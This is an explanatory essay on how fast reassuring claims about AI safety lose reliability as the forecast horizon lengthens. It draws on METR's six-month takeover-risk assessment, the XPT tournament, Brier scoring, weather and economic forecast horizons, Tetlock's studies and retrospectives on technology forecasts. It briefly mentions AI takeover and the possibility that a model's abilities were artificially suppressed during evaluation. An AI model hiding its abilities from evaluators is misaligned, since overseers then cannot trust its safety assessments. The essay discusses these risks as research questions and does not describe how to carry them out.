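# How quickly reassuring claims about AI safety lose reliability as the time horizon lengthens

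## What is a reassuring claim about AI safety, and how is its reliability measured?

A reassuring claim about AI safety is a statement that AI systems do not or will not cause severe harm, or that something will prevent them from doing so, over a stated or implied period. AI companies make such claims when they release a model, outside evaluators make them after testing one, and forecasters make them about whole decades. Some claims cover only the next few months and others run to the end of the century, and forecasts are usually less accurate over longer periods.

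Reassuring claims about AI safety can cover months or decades. In November 2025 METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's systems over the next six months "very low", provided that progress stayed on trend. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports a longer-term forecast from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. The superforecasters among them put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year.

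Both claims are forecasts. Much of the report behind METR's claim describes tests on a model that already existed, but METR had to extrapolate to cover models that OpenAI had yet to build. Even "this model is safe to release" is a prediction about what will happen once people use the model. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger says that people who think about complex topics are implicitly making forecasts and relying on other people's. A forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date on which someone can check it. It is six months for METR's claim and about 78 years for the superforecasters' estimate for 2100.

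### What the claims rest on

Reassuring claims about AI safety can be sorted by what supports them, which determines what would undo them. The narrowest claims rest on an ability the model lacks. *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, OpenAI's safety document for the model of that name, states that the model does not reach the level OpenAI calls "High" on AI self-improvement. Claims that rest on a trend, such as METR's assessment, add that at the observed pace of progress the ability will still be missing on some later date. Claims that rest on safeguards assume the model has the ability. OpenAI treats the same model as High in biology and deploys it with protections, so the reassurance about biology depends on how well those protections hold up against people trying to get around them.

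Some claims depend instead on governments, companies or the public noticing a growing danger and acting in time. Such a claim is a forecast about politics and organisations, and even very good measurements of a model provide almost no evidence for or against it.

The remaining supports are that dangerous AI is far off and that advanced AI will be benign. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) places both on a tree of possible outcomes. Transformative AI (AI that changes the economy on a very large scale) may never arrive, in which case AI poses no existential risk. It may also arrive without taking over, or take over while pursuing goals fully compatible with human welfare, although the tree includes a path to disaster even in that last case. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, includes a more hopeful argument for benign AI. The argument is that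 humanity already faces threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and superintelligent AI could neutralise them, so AI is more likely to save humanity from self-destruction than to cause it. This conclusion needs a premise about what the AI will want, because being able to neutralise a threat does not imply wanting to.

Real claims often combine these supports. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when asked to assume that general or transformative AI arrives by 2070, so a good part of their reassurance came from expecting such AI to arrive later or never. Combining supports can make a claim more reliable, because the conclusion may still hold if one support fails. But the supports are not independent. A sudden jump in AI ability would at the same time break the trend, bring dangerous AI nearer and expose today's safeguards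 to a stronger system than any they were tested on.

### Accuracy and skill

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A low score may only mean that the questions were easy. *Forecast verification*, a guide written by meteorologists, therefore separates accuracy from skill, which is accuracy relative to some reference forecast on the same questions. That reference is the baseline: a simple rule such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues". For the Brier score,

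skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score).

Zero means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative number means that the rule did better.

Accuracy depends on two further properties, calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can have either without the other. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about a fifth of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance occur. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

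Suppose there are 100 questions, each asking whether some rare disaster will strike a particular place this year, and that disaster strikes in two of them. The baseline is "no disaster anywhere". Four people answer:

| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.2500 | −11.5 |
| 0% on every question | 0.0200 | 0 |
| 2% on every question | 0.0196 | 0.02 |
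| 40% on five questions, including the two disasters; 0% on the rest | 0.0120 | 0.40 |

The person who always answers "no" is right 98 times in 100 and has a Brier score that would be superb on a set of evenly balanced questions, but their skill is zero because their answers are identical to the baseline. Their calibration is not bad (0% stated, 2% observed). However, they show no discrimination, because they gave the two places that needed a warning the same answer as the 98 that did not. The person in the last row knew something, but their raw Brier score is only 0.008 better. *Forecast verification* states the general rule that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any real skill.

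*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts a real case, from 1884, in which a count of correct answers ranked a forecaster with real information below a rule with none. J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. But Finley's forecasts showed considerable discrimination, since tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts and only 23 of the other 2,703. His problem was calibration, because a flat "tornado" amounts to saying 100% where the record supported 28%. Had he said 28% on those occasions and 1% on the others, his Brier score (lower is better) would have been 0.0153, against 0.0182 for always forecasting no tornado. Those two percentages come from hindsight, so this is the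 best case for him.

The scoring may be partly to blame. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) compares two forecasters of an event that happens one time in ten, one who always says 0% and one who always says 25%. The first gets the better expected Brier score, by 1/80. Jewson regards this as a plain mistake, since that forecaster has ruled out something that happens fairly often, and recommends scoring by likelihood instead, which is the probability that the forecasts gave to everything that actually occurred. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it 0%, the likelihood of that forecaster's whole record is zero. The criticism is limited, because a forecaster who says the correct 10% still gets the best expected Brier score. Likelihood also penalizes the 0% forecast only after the event has happened, so in a record with no events, both measures rank the lowest forecast first.

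### A record of quiet years

AI has not caused a catastrophe so far, so anyone who has predicted every year that it would not has been right every time. Someone who always predicted safety without looking at any evidence would have made the same forecasts.

A run of years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. Call the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened before, the hazard. Suppose it is constant, and one person estimates it at 1% and another at 5%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the first person is right and 60% if the second is. Ten such years therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of 1.5, which should change anyone's opinion only a little. It would take about 73 years without a catastrophe to reach a factor of 20. An optimist who puts the hazard at 0% would score better than both of them every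 year until a catastrophe happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172 in the 2022 tournament, whose outcomes are known. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assume either that nothing changes or that the current trend continues. The institute, which ran the tournament, attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. It also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these short-term questions and views of risk by 2100, so we can't simply adopt the long-term views of the forecasters who did well on them.

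*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) accepts that ordinary accuracy scoring suits this subject badly, because feedback is slow and the probabilities are often below 1%. Its main remedy is reciprocal scoring. Organisers split proven forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer, which yields a score within days. The paper rates this a silver standard, below the gold standard of actual outcomes. The method rewards people for knowing what other careful forecasters think, so if they all share an error, they will all score well.

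### Three ways for a claim to fail

The plainest failure is that the claim proves false: it said there would be no severe harm within the period, and there was.

A claim can also lose its evidence while remaining true. METR's assessment covered six months. After that, the risk may well have stayed very low, but the assessment was no longer a reason to think so. The evidence can also lapse before the period ends. METR relied on assurances from OpenAI, such as that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities in the model, without independently verifying them. If one of those assurances had turned out to be wrong in the second month, the assessment would have lost part of its support then, even if nobody had been harmed. An expired claim is evidence of neither safety nor danger, though people easily mistake it for a false one.

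The third failure is vagueness. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old forecasts that looked ten years or more ahead and found many that nobody could mark right or wrong. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining how accurate a reliable forecast must be. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked because it gives a figure and a date. Muehlhauser adds that long-range forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and that words like "likely" cover hugely varying degrees of confidence. The claim "AI will remain under human control" gives no date, no test of control and no probability. METR's claim is far more precise because it gives a period and specific routes to disaster, but "very low" is not a number, so nobody can check its calibration.

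### Untested and tested forecasts

A claim may avoid all three failures and still come from someone with no skill, or with skill that nobody has measured. A kind of forecast has no demonstrated skill if nobody has shown that it beats a baseline. Saying that it has been shown to have no skill is a much stronger claim, which requires many forecasts with known outcomes, a baseline on the same questions, and a comparison in which the forecasters could have beaten the baseline but did not.

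Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts mostly asked about events one to five years off. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the study presented no data bearing directly on whether forecasting beyond that range is futile, although it has a reputation for proving this. When they later tested longer horizons, they used only questions about changes that occurred in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. With rarer changes, always answering "no" would have been almost impossible to beat.

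Individual forecasters did not beat a forecast of "nothing changes" on the tournament's 38 questions with known outcomes. This is evidence against their skill on questions of that type, though 38 is a small number. The question about extinction by 2100 has no result yet. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such a long span, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events. The 0.38% forecast may be about right or off by a factor of a hundred, and so may the 3% that the tournament's domain experts gave for the same question.

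## How fast does forecasting accuracy fall over the first few years?

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but meteorologists, economists and psychologists have scored many thousands of forecasts over days, quarters and years. Local weather forecasts stop beating their baseline after about three weeks, and forecasts of economic growth after about half a year. Political forecasts lose accuracy more slowly. In a study of 284 experts, accuracy fell only modestly between forecasts for the next year or two and forecasts for the next three to five. In records of human judgment, however, questions about the distant future differ in kind from questions about next month, so a naive comparison can make forecasts appear to get better with distance.

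### Weather

Weather forecasts are judged against climatology, the spread of conditions a place has had at that time of year in the past. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and treat the runs, called an ensemble, as a probability forecast. *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, a technical memorandum from the European weather centre ECMWF, defines the skill horizon as the lead time at which the ensemble is no longer more accurate than climatology. ECMWF puts it at about 22 days for one standard variable, the height at which air pressure drops to 500 hectopascals, at individual points in the Northern Hemisphere.

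Weather forecasts lose most of their skill long before a few years have passed. ECMWF reports that its ensemble forecasts of lower-atmosphere temperatures over Europe kept a skill score of at least 25% for more than ten days for the first time after an upgrade refined the ensemble's grid from 18 to 9 kilometres.

Forecasts lose accuracy because small errors grow. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, in which errors in a simulated atmosphere doubled every five days. If errors double at a steady rate, halving the error in the starting conditions through better measurement extends the forecast by only one doubling time, or a few days. A 2019 study that Vonich and Hakim cite calculated that even a tenfold cut in today's starting errors would extend single-run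 forecasts for the middle latitudes only to about 15 days. Ensemble forecasts stay accurate longer because averaging many runs cancels some of the random error.

Two weeks may not be a fundamental limit. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and adjusted its starting conditions step by step until its forecasts matched the weather that had followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a subset of 61 forecasts, which they optimised over 32 days, some skill remained at day 33. But the method requires knowing the weather it is supposed to predict. It shows that starting conditions exist that let a model forecast a month ahead, but nobody has found a way to identify them in time. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting conditions to a different model, the improvement peaked at 21%, on day four, so part of the gain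 came from offsetting GraphCast's own faults. The demonstrated horizon for real forecasts is still about three weeks.

### Growth and inflation

For an economic variable such as GDP growth, the natural baseline is its long-run mean. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, designed a statistical test for the range at which forecasts stop adding anything to it. They count a forecast as uninformative if

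average squared forecast error ≥ variance of the variable,

because the variance is the squared error that someone would make on average by always stating the mean. The procedure starts with the current quarter and moves one quarter further ahead at a time. It stops at the first range where the data no longer show that the forecasts contain information, and the range before that is the maximum informative horizon. One version of the test compares the two sides of the formula directly. The other asks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated, which is kinder to a forecaster who is always a little too high but gets the ups and downs right.

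Breitung and Knüppel applied both versions to the average forecasts from Consensus Economics' surveys of professional forecasters. They covered the G7 countries and the euro area, with forecasts up to six quarters ahead and at most 79 quarters of outcomes between 1996 and 2016. For quarterly GDP growth, the median horizon across these economies was 1.5 quarters on one test and 2 on the other. Results for individual economies ranged from one quarter in Japan and Canada to five in Italy, though only one test gave five.

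Inflation forecasts appeared to do better, with a median of three quarters on both tests, but mostly because the survey asks for inflation over a whole year. A forecast for two quarters ahead therefore covers some price changes that have already happened, and anyone who knows those will beat the mean without any foresight. Breitung and Knüppel calculate that this overlap alone should let a forecaster with information on the current quarter reach three quarters. At longer ranges, the professionals largely stopped trying to beat the mean. Their 2016 forecasts of US inflation settled at about 2.3%, close to the average of 2.27% over the whole period.

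Inflation forecasts for Japan were one exception. Breitung and Knüppel had left out periods with large changes in value-added tax, and when they included those periods, the forecasts stayed informative for at least six quarters. Governments announce such tax rises well in advance, so forecasters knew about much of the change in inflation before it happened.

How far ahead forecasts are informative also depends on how the variable is defined. Breitung and Knüppel cite earlier work in which forecasts of growth from one quarter to the next were barely informative beyond one quarter, while forecasts of growth over a whole year were informative for about four quarters. In the version of their own study published in 2021, they conclude that forecasts of the main economic variables are "barely informative beyond two to four quarters ahead".

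The tests can also miss real information. In one of Breitung and Knüppel's simulations, the forecasts contained some information four or more periods ahead, but the tests detected it that far out in only 1% to 3% of runs and usually found information only one period ahead. The missed information was slight, and at those ranges the simulated forecasts had larger errors than predicting the mean would have. Professional forecasters have demonstrated skill at predicting economic growth up to about two quarters ahead.

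*How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, a Bank of Canada paper, points out that meteorologists seldom publish forecasts so far ahead that they no longer beat the baseline. Economists have had little agreed information on how far ahead forecasts of their own variables beat it, so a reader can't tell whether a five-year growth forecast is any more informative than the mean.

### People forecasting up to a year ahead

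The Good Judgment Project was a large forecasting study that Philip Tetlock helped lead and that reported to IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from one of the project's unpublished reports in the footnotes to his review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The chart covers three years of the project and plots accuracy against the number of days left before a question closed. Accuracy here means discrimination, which is how often forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1.

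About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance at that range, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Just before questions closed, both groups were almost always right. So the superforecasters' accuracy fell mostly as the horizon lengthened to four months, and hardly at all over the next eight. Muehlhauser infers that their accuracy might decline "fairly slowly" over longer horizons too, but stresses that we can't know.

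That inference is fragile. Most forecasts in the project looked only one to six months ahead, so the results for longer horizons, which matter most here, rest on an unusual minority of questions. The superforecasters were also chosen for their accuracy on this sort of question. The ordinary participants, who scored about 0.5 a year out, may better indicate how accurately an intelligent person without a proven record forecasts a year ahead.

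### When distant questions look easier

Two public websites, PredictionBook and Metaculus, hold forecasts by hobbyists over longer ranges. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published an analysis by Charles Dillon of 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts on 14,033 questions. The scores improved with distance:

| Time until the answer was known | Forecasts | Brier score (lower is better) | Score expected if perfectly calibrated |
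|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The last column suggests that forecasts on the longest questions scored better because those questions were easier, not because people can predict five years ahead more accurately than five months. It gives a calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score, which depends only on how close the stated probabilities are to 0% or 100%. This was lowest for the longest questions, so people were giving more extreme answers to them, presumably because more of those questions had an answer that looked obvious from the start.

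niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, an earlier analysis on which Dillon built, found the same pattern by other means. Across about 44,000 PredictionBook forecasts, the correlation between distance and Brier score was −0.02, so more distant forecasts scored very slightly better. Across about 48,000 data points from Metaculus it was +0.02. The Metaculus figures are moving averages of the whole community's forecasts, so they are not directly comparable with PredictionBook's individual ones. When niplav pooled the forecasts on each question and compared whole questions with one another, longer questions again scored slightly better on PredictionBook, and on Metaculus the relationship was indistinguishable from zero.

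Both analysts suspect Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Suppose that election forecasts have an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.15 a month ahead and 0.25 a year ahead, and that forecasts of changes to national borders score 0.02 and 0.06. Accuracy falls on both subjects as the horizon lengthens. But if nine in ten of the month-ahead forecasts concern elections and nine in ten of the year-ahead forecasts concern borders, the overall average improves from 0.137 to 0.079.

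A website's or person's excellent record on five-year questions mostly reflects which questions somebody chose to ask. It supports a reassuring five-year claim about AI only if the AI question is about as hard as those were, and nobody can reliably measure that in advance.

Dillon also found that, on both sites, the events people asked about happened less often than forecasters expected, especially over longer periods. Using half of the data on the more active PredictionBook users, he fitted a simple correction for each range. It would lower a forecast of 50% to about 45% for questions under a year and to about 32% for those over five years. He advises caution about these fits, which did not work especially well on the other half of the data. One reason for the bias may be that most questions take the form "will X happen?", and a specific, plausible-sounding event seems more likely than it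 is. Moving every long-range forecast slightly towards "no" would have improved forecasters' scores, even without any knowledge of the subjects.

### Following one question over time

Comparing early and late forecasts on the same question avoids this problem. For each question, niplav fitted a line relating the Brier score to the number of days remaining, then averaged the lines, giving more weight to questions with more forecasts. The reversal disappeared, and on Metaculus the score worsened by about 0.03 for every ten extra days remaining. On PredictionBook, counting only the 849 questions with at least ten forecasts, it worsened by about 0.025.

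The direction of this result is believable, but the speed is not, because both lines would predict impossible Brier scores, above 1, if extended beyond about a year. niplav also tried curves that flatten out at 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and calculated when forecasts would approach it. For individual forecasts on Metaculus, one type of curve gave 3.6 years and another gave 75 days. For PredictionBook, the two types gave 18 years and less than a day. Those last two estimates differ by a factor of about 100,000, although both curves are reasonable and were fitted to the same data, so the data contain almost no information about the horizon. The median forecast on either site was made only about four months ahead, and fewer than a quarter were made more than a year ahead.

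Even when the question is held fixed, accuracy can improve simply because less time remains, a problem that also affects the Good Judgment Project's chart. Many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. Suppose a question asks whether a country will have a coup by 31 December, the hazard is constant through the year, and the correct probability on 1 January is 50%. If no coup has happened by 1 December, the correct probability is about 6%, because only a month is left. The expected Brier score has improved from 0.25 to about 0.05, although forecasters have learned only that the country has not had a coup yet. Part of the measured decay within questions therefore reflects the length of the remaining window rather than a real loss of foresight.

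### Experts at one to five years

A better design is to ask the same people, at the same time, to forecast the same variable over a shorter and a longer period. Tetlock did this in the research for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked, for instance, which party would control a legislature after the next election and after the next two, or how taxes and public spending would change over two years and over five. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, participants rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10 for likelihood, with the ratings adding up to 10, and Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. The project ran for almost 20 years.

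Muehlhauser gives the results by range. "Short" here means one to two years and "long" usually means three to five, with a few longer forecasts that had already come due. Converted to percentages by Tetlock's own rules of thumb, they are roughly these:

| Forecasters | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency, short → long | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted, short → long |
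|---|---|---|
| Experts in the subject | 15 → 16 points | 16% → 13% |
| Non-experts | 15 → 14 points | 14% → 13% |

These declines are small, and the non-experts' calibration even improved slightly, but accuracy was low to begin with. Even at the shorter range, experts predicted only about a sixth of the variation, and their slim advantage over non-experts in discrimination disappeared at the longer range.

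Tetlock's project found that experts struggled to outperform specialists from other fields. They also had trouble beating forecasts that simply extrapolated base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Popular accounts make the experts sound worse. Big Think, in a typical version, reports that after 82,361 predictions Tetlock concluded that experts did little better than "a dart-throwing chimpanzee". Tetlock and colleagues have since written that the project did not show that experts' forecasts were no better than a chimp's darts, and that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

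The two versions differ in the baseline. A chimp throwing darts at three outcomes picks each a third of the time, which is a very weak rule when one of the outcomes is "about the same as now". Experts beat that rule, but they did not reliably beat the much better rule of assuming that things will keep changing about as often as they have before. The correction therefore restores some of the experts' reputation for accuracy, but it still leaves them with little of the skill that would justify consulting one.

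Tetlock himself encouraged a pessimistic reading of the longer forecasts when he wrote with Dan Gardner in 2015 that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser agrees that it did, but says the differences in the scores were smaller than he had assumed when he first heard the claim. Accuracy can also decline toward chance without reaching it.

### What sets the rate of decay

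Weather is a chaotic system, so small errors compound until they swamp the forecast. Even in a chaotic system, how fast accuracy falls depends on what forecasters are predicting. ECMWF has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and monthly ones since 2004, and explains that forecasts can extend past the two-week limit if forecasters carefully define the scales they want to predict. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon two months from now, but a forecast of whether the season will be warmer than usual over a large region may still have some skill, because many of the small errors average out.

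Some systems become easier to predict with time. niplav's example is a double pendulum, a pendulum hanging from the end of another, which swings chaotically when released. Its position one second from now is hard to predict, but in an hour it will be hanging straight down. Such a forecast depends on knowing that the system will settle and where. Most arguments about long-run outcomes in politics or technology would first have to establish both.

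Accuracy also falls more slowly for things that rarely change quickly, such as national borders and the list of nuclear powers, because today's situation remains a good guide for years. Tetlock and colleagues compare forecasting such changes to the work of a structural engineer, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how fast the risk rises from the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. Slow change preserves accuracy more than skill, though, because baseline forecasts benefit just as much. Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody needed to be a geopolitical genius to see that Pakistan was likelier to acquire nuclear weapons than Ireland. To show skill, forecasters must know which of the plausible candidates will change. When they followed forecasts for up to 25 years, accuracy fell faster on topics where experts had no advantage even at short range.

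Feedback is the remaining influence, and the evidence for it is weaker than commonly assumed. Weather forecasters learn every day how they did, and Tetlock and colleagues expect expertise to add predictive value only where experts get the feedback they need to turn knowledge into accurate judgments. On PredictionBook, people who had made a single forecast had an average Brier score of 0.245 (lower is better), barely better than always saying 50%, while those with more than a hundred averaged 0.153. Practice could explain the difference, but so could bad forecasters giving up. Dillon compared the first 50 and last 50 forecasts of the frequent users and found no improvement, with scores going from 0.153 to 0.156. Scores for everyone who answered the same questions worsened more, from 0.147 to 0.156, so the later questions may have been harder and the frequent users may have learned something.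 The frequent users also made their last forecasts before many of their early ones had come due, which limited the feedback they could learn from.

At longer ranges, that delay becomes the main obstacle. Rethink Priorities observes that someone could make hundreds of ten-year forecasts today and learn nothing directly from them for ten years. Anyone who then drew the wrong lesson might need another ten years to discover the mistake. The forecasts also wouldn't be independent tests, because one surprise can make many of them wrong at once. Dillon expects that the pandemic affected forecasts made in 2015 on a wide range of topics. Ten-year forecasts about AI would share errors in the same way, since most of them depend on the same guess about how fast AI will improve.

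## Has anyone shown forecasting skill at ten years or more?

One small study has shown skill at this range, but only on narrow topics. In 1988 and 1997, specialists in nuclear weapons estimated which countries would acquire the bomb over the next 25 years, and they did clearly better than simple rules. Most of the other evidence comes from old predictions about technology and the economy that researchers later scored. Between 14% and 76% of these came true, depending on who chose the predictions and how they scored them. Almost none of the studies has a baseline good enough to show whether the forecasters had any skill.

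### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The nuclear forecasts were a sideline of Philip Tetlock's research on political experts. Tetlock put the questions to 13 people in 1988 and to 34 in 1997, and the last forecast period ended in 2022. Each year's list had 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries. Participants gave the probability that each would officially declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Fifteen participants counted as experts on proliferation because they had worked or written on it, and nine counted as experts on borders.

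India, Pakistan and North Korea went on to test weapons. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so the answer was "yes" to 5 of the 42 nuclear questions, a base rate of 12% over 25 years. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases, or 23%. Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasts with two rules. "No change" gives every event a probability of zero. The base-rate rule gives every event the frequency with which such events turned out to happen over that period. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so this second rule is hard to beat. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

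| Subject | Years ahead | "No change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three periods, proliferation experts had an average score of 0.034 and the other participants 0.057. At 25 years the experts' score was half that of the base-rate rule, a skill of about 0.5, while the non-experts' skill was about 0.2. The experts were also better at distinguishing the countries that went nuclear within 25 years from those that did not, giving them average probabilities of 72% and 9%, against 52% and 13% for the non-experts. When experts gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for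 non-experts, so they were not simply raising the alarm more often.

Expertise made no difference on questions about borders. Both groups beat the base-rate rule, but their skill relative to it fell from about a third at five and ten years to about an eighth at 25. Errors grew 2.5 times faster with each year added to the forecast horizon than they did on questions about nuclear weapons.

Tetlock and colleagues think the nuclear questions were easier because people understand the causes better. Building a bomb relies on well-defined science, whereas nobody has comparable principles for predicting when a region will secede. They suggest that four questions may be enough to reproduce the experts' judgments: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, military strikes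 or economic help could persuade it to stop. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

The experts also stayed ahead on the harder cases. Tetlock and colleagues scored these separately because any newspaper reader might have ruled out Sweden and Brazil. They started with the three countries that did acquire weapons, then used wider sets that added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, and the experts stayed ahead each time. The experts' lead also held when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran, which came close to building a bomb, had built one.

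The result depends on three countries. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of candidate, starting year and period as separate observations, although someone who was right about Pakistan at ten years was very likely to be right about it at 25. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge small samples, a crude measure of expertise and a rushed schedule that left participants about a minute per country. Participants also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to write 0%. Of all answers, 65% were zero. The researchers describe the exercise as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They were looking for any subject on which people could forecast so far ahead, and they probably found one.

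### The question about nuclear war

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This is much closer to a question about AI catastrophe, because the event would be disastrous and had not happened in the decades since 1945, which people were using as their guide. Proliferation experts gave it a 5% chance within ten years and 11% within 25, while the other participants gave it 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts got better Brier scores.

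Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had occurred between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). They call this a cautionary tale about experts who are more dismissive of a danger than other people are. Twenty-five years without a nuclear war don't settle which group was right, because, as the researchers point out, the true annual chance could have been 5% or a billion times smaller.

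The experts' success on proliferation doesn't help with the longer forecasts either, because the two groups nearly agreed. They put the chance of nuclear war at 29% and 30% within 50 years, and at 40% and 42% within 100 years, so trusting the experts completely would give almost the same estimate as ignoring them.

### Technology forecasts

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a technology forecast as successful if the predicted year was wrong by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. By this test, 38% to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more ahead did. Tarsney, in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, quotes their conclusion that the long-term forecasts had "a worse success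 rate than a random guess".

Part of the trouble was timing. Fye and colleagues found that experts' forecasts were the most likely to name events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. An expert's forecast fails this test whether the invention arrives 15 years later than predicted or never arrives. For a ten-year claim about safety, that error in timing could matter as much as being wrong altogether.

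Open Philanthropy commissioned the same group to do a larger study of long-term forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Limits to Growth* and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They contained 761 forecasts that were made at least ten years ahead and were clear enough to assess. Mullins's team could determine the outcomes of 435, and about 35% of those forecasts succeeded under the same 30% rule. Success rates ranged from about 18% for economic forecasts to 41% for demographic ones.

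This time accuracy did not fall as the time horizon lengthened. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The scoring rule is more lenient for longer forecasts, since a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine years and still pass, but Mullins saw no clear trend in the size of the timing errors either. The difference between the two studies is more worrying. Long-range technology forecasts succeeded 14% of the time in the first and 37% of the time in the second, although the same group scored both by the same rule, so the choice of documents apparently affects the results more than anything the studies set out to measure.

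Mullins compared seven forecasting methods with a random guess, which had a 21% chance of success. The guess was a year picked at random from the next 36, for an event that could fall anywhere in a span of 59 years. Mullins concludes that all seven methods did better than guessing, including expert judgment, which succeeded only 17% of the time. But the test could only have detected methods that were significantly worse than guessing, so passing it is not evidence that a method is better. Trend analysis, models and scenarios had success rates between 31% and 49%, far enough above 21% to pass a test of whether they beat guessing.

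Even for those methods, beating random guesses is a low standard. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, finds the random-guess comparisons in both it and its predecessor unconvincing. A fairer comparison would be with a rule such as "the recent trend continues". Extrapolations from measured trends were the most successful of the larger groups of forecasts, at 49%, so the method that did best was close to the baseline normally used in this subject. The comparison with experts is weak, though, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Some of that study's predictions are also hard to score. For example, it expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had already been in use since 1942.

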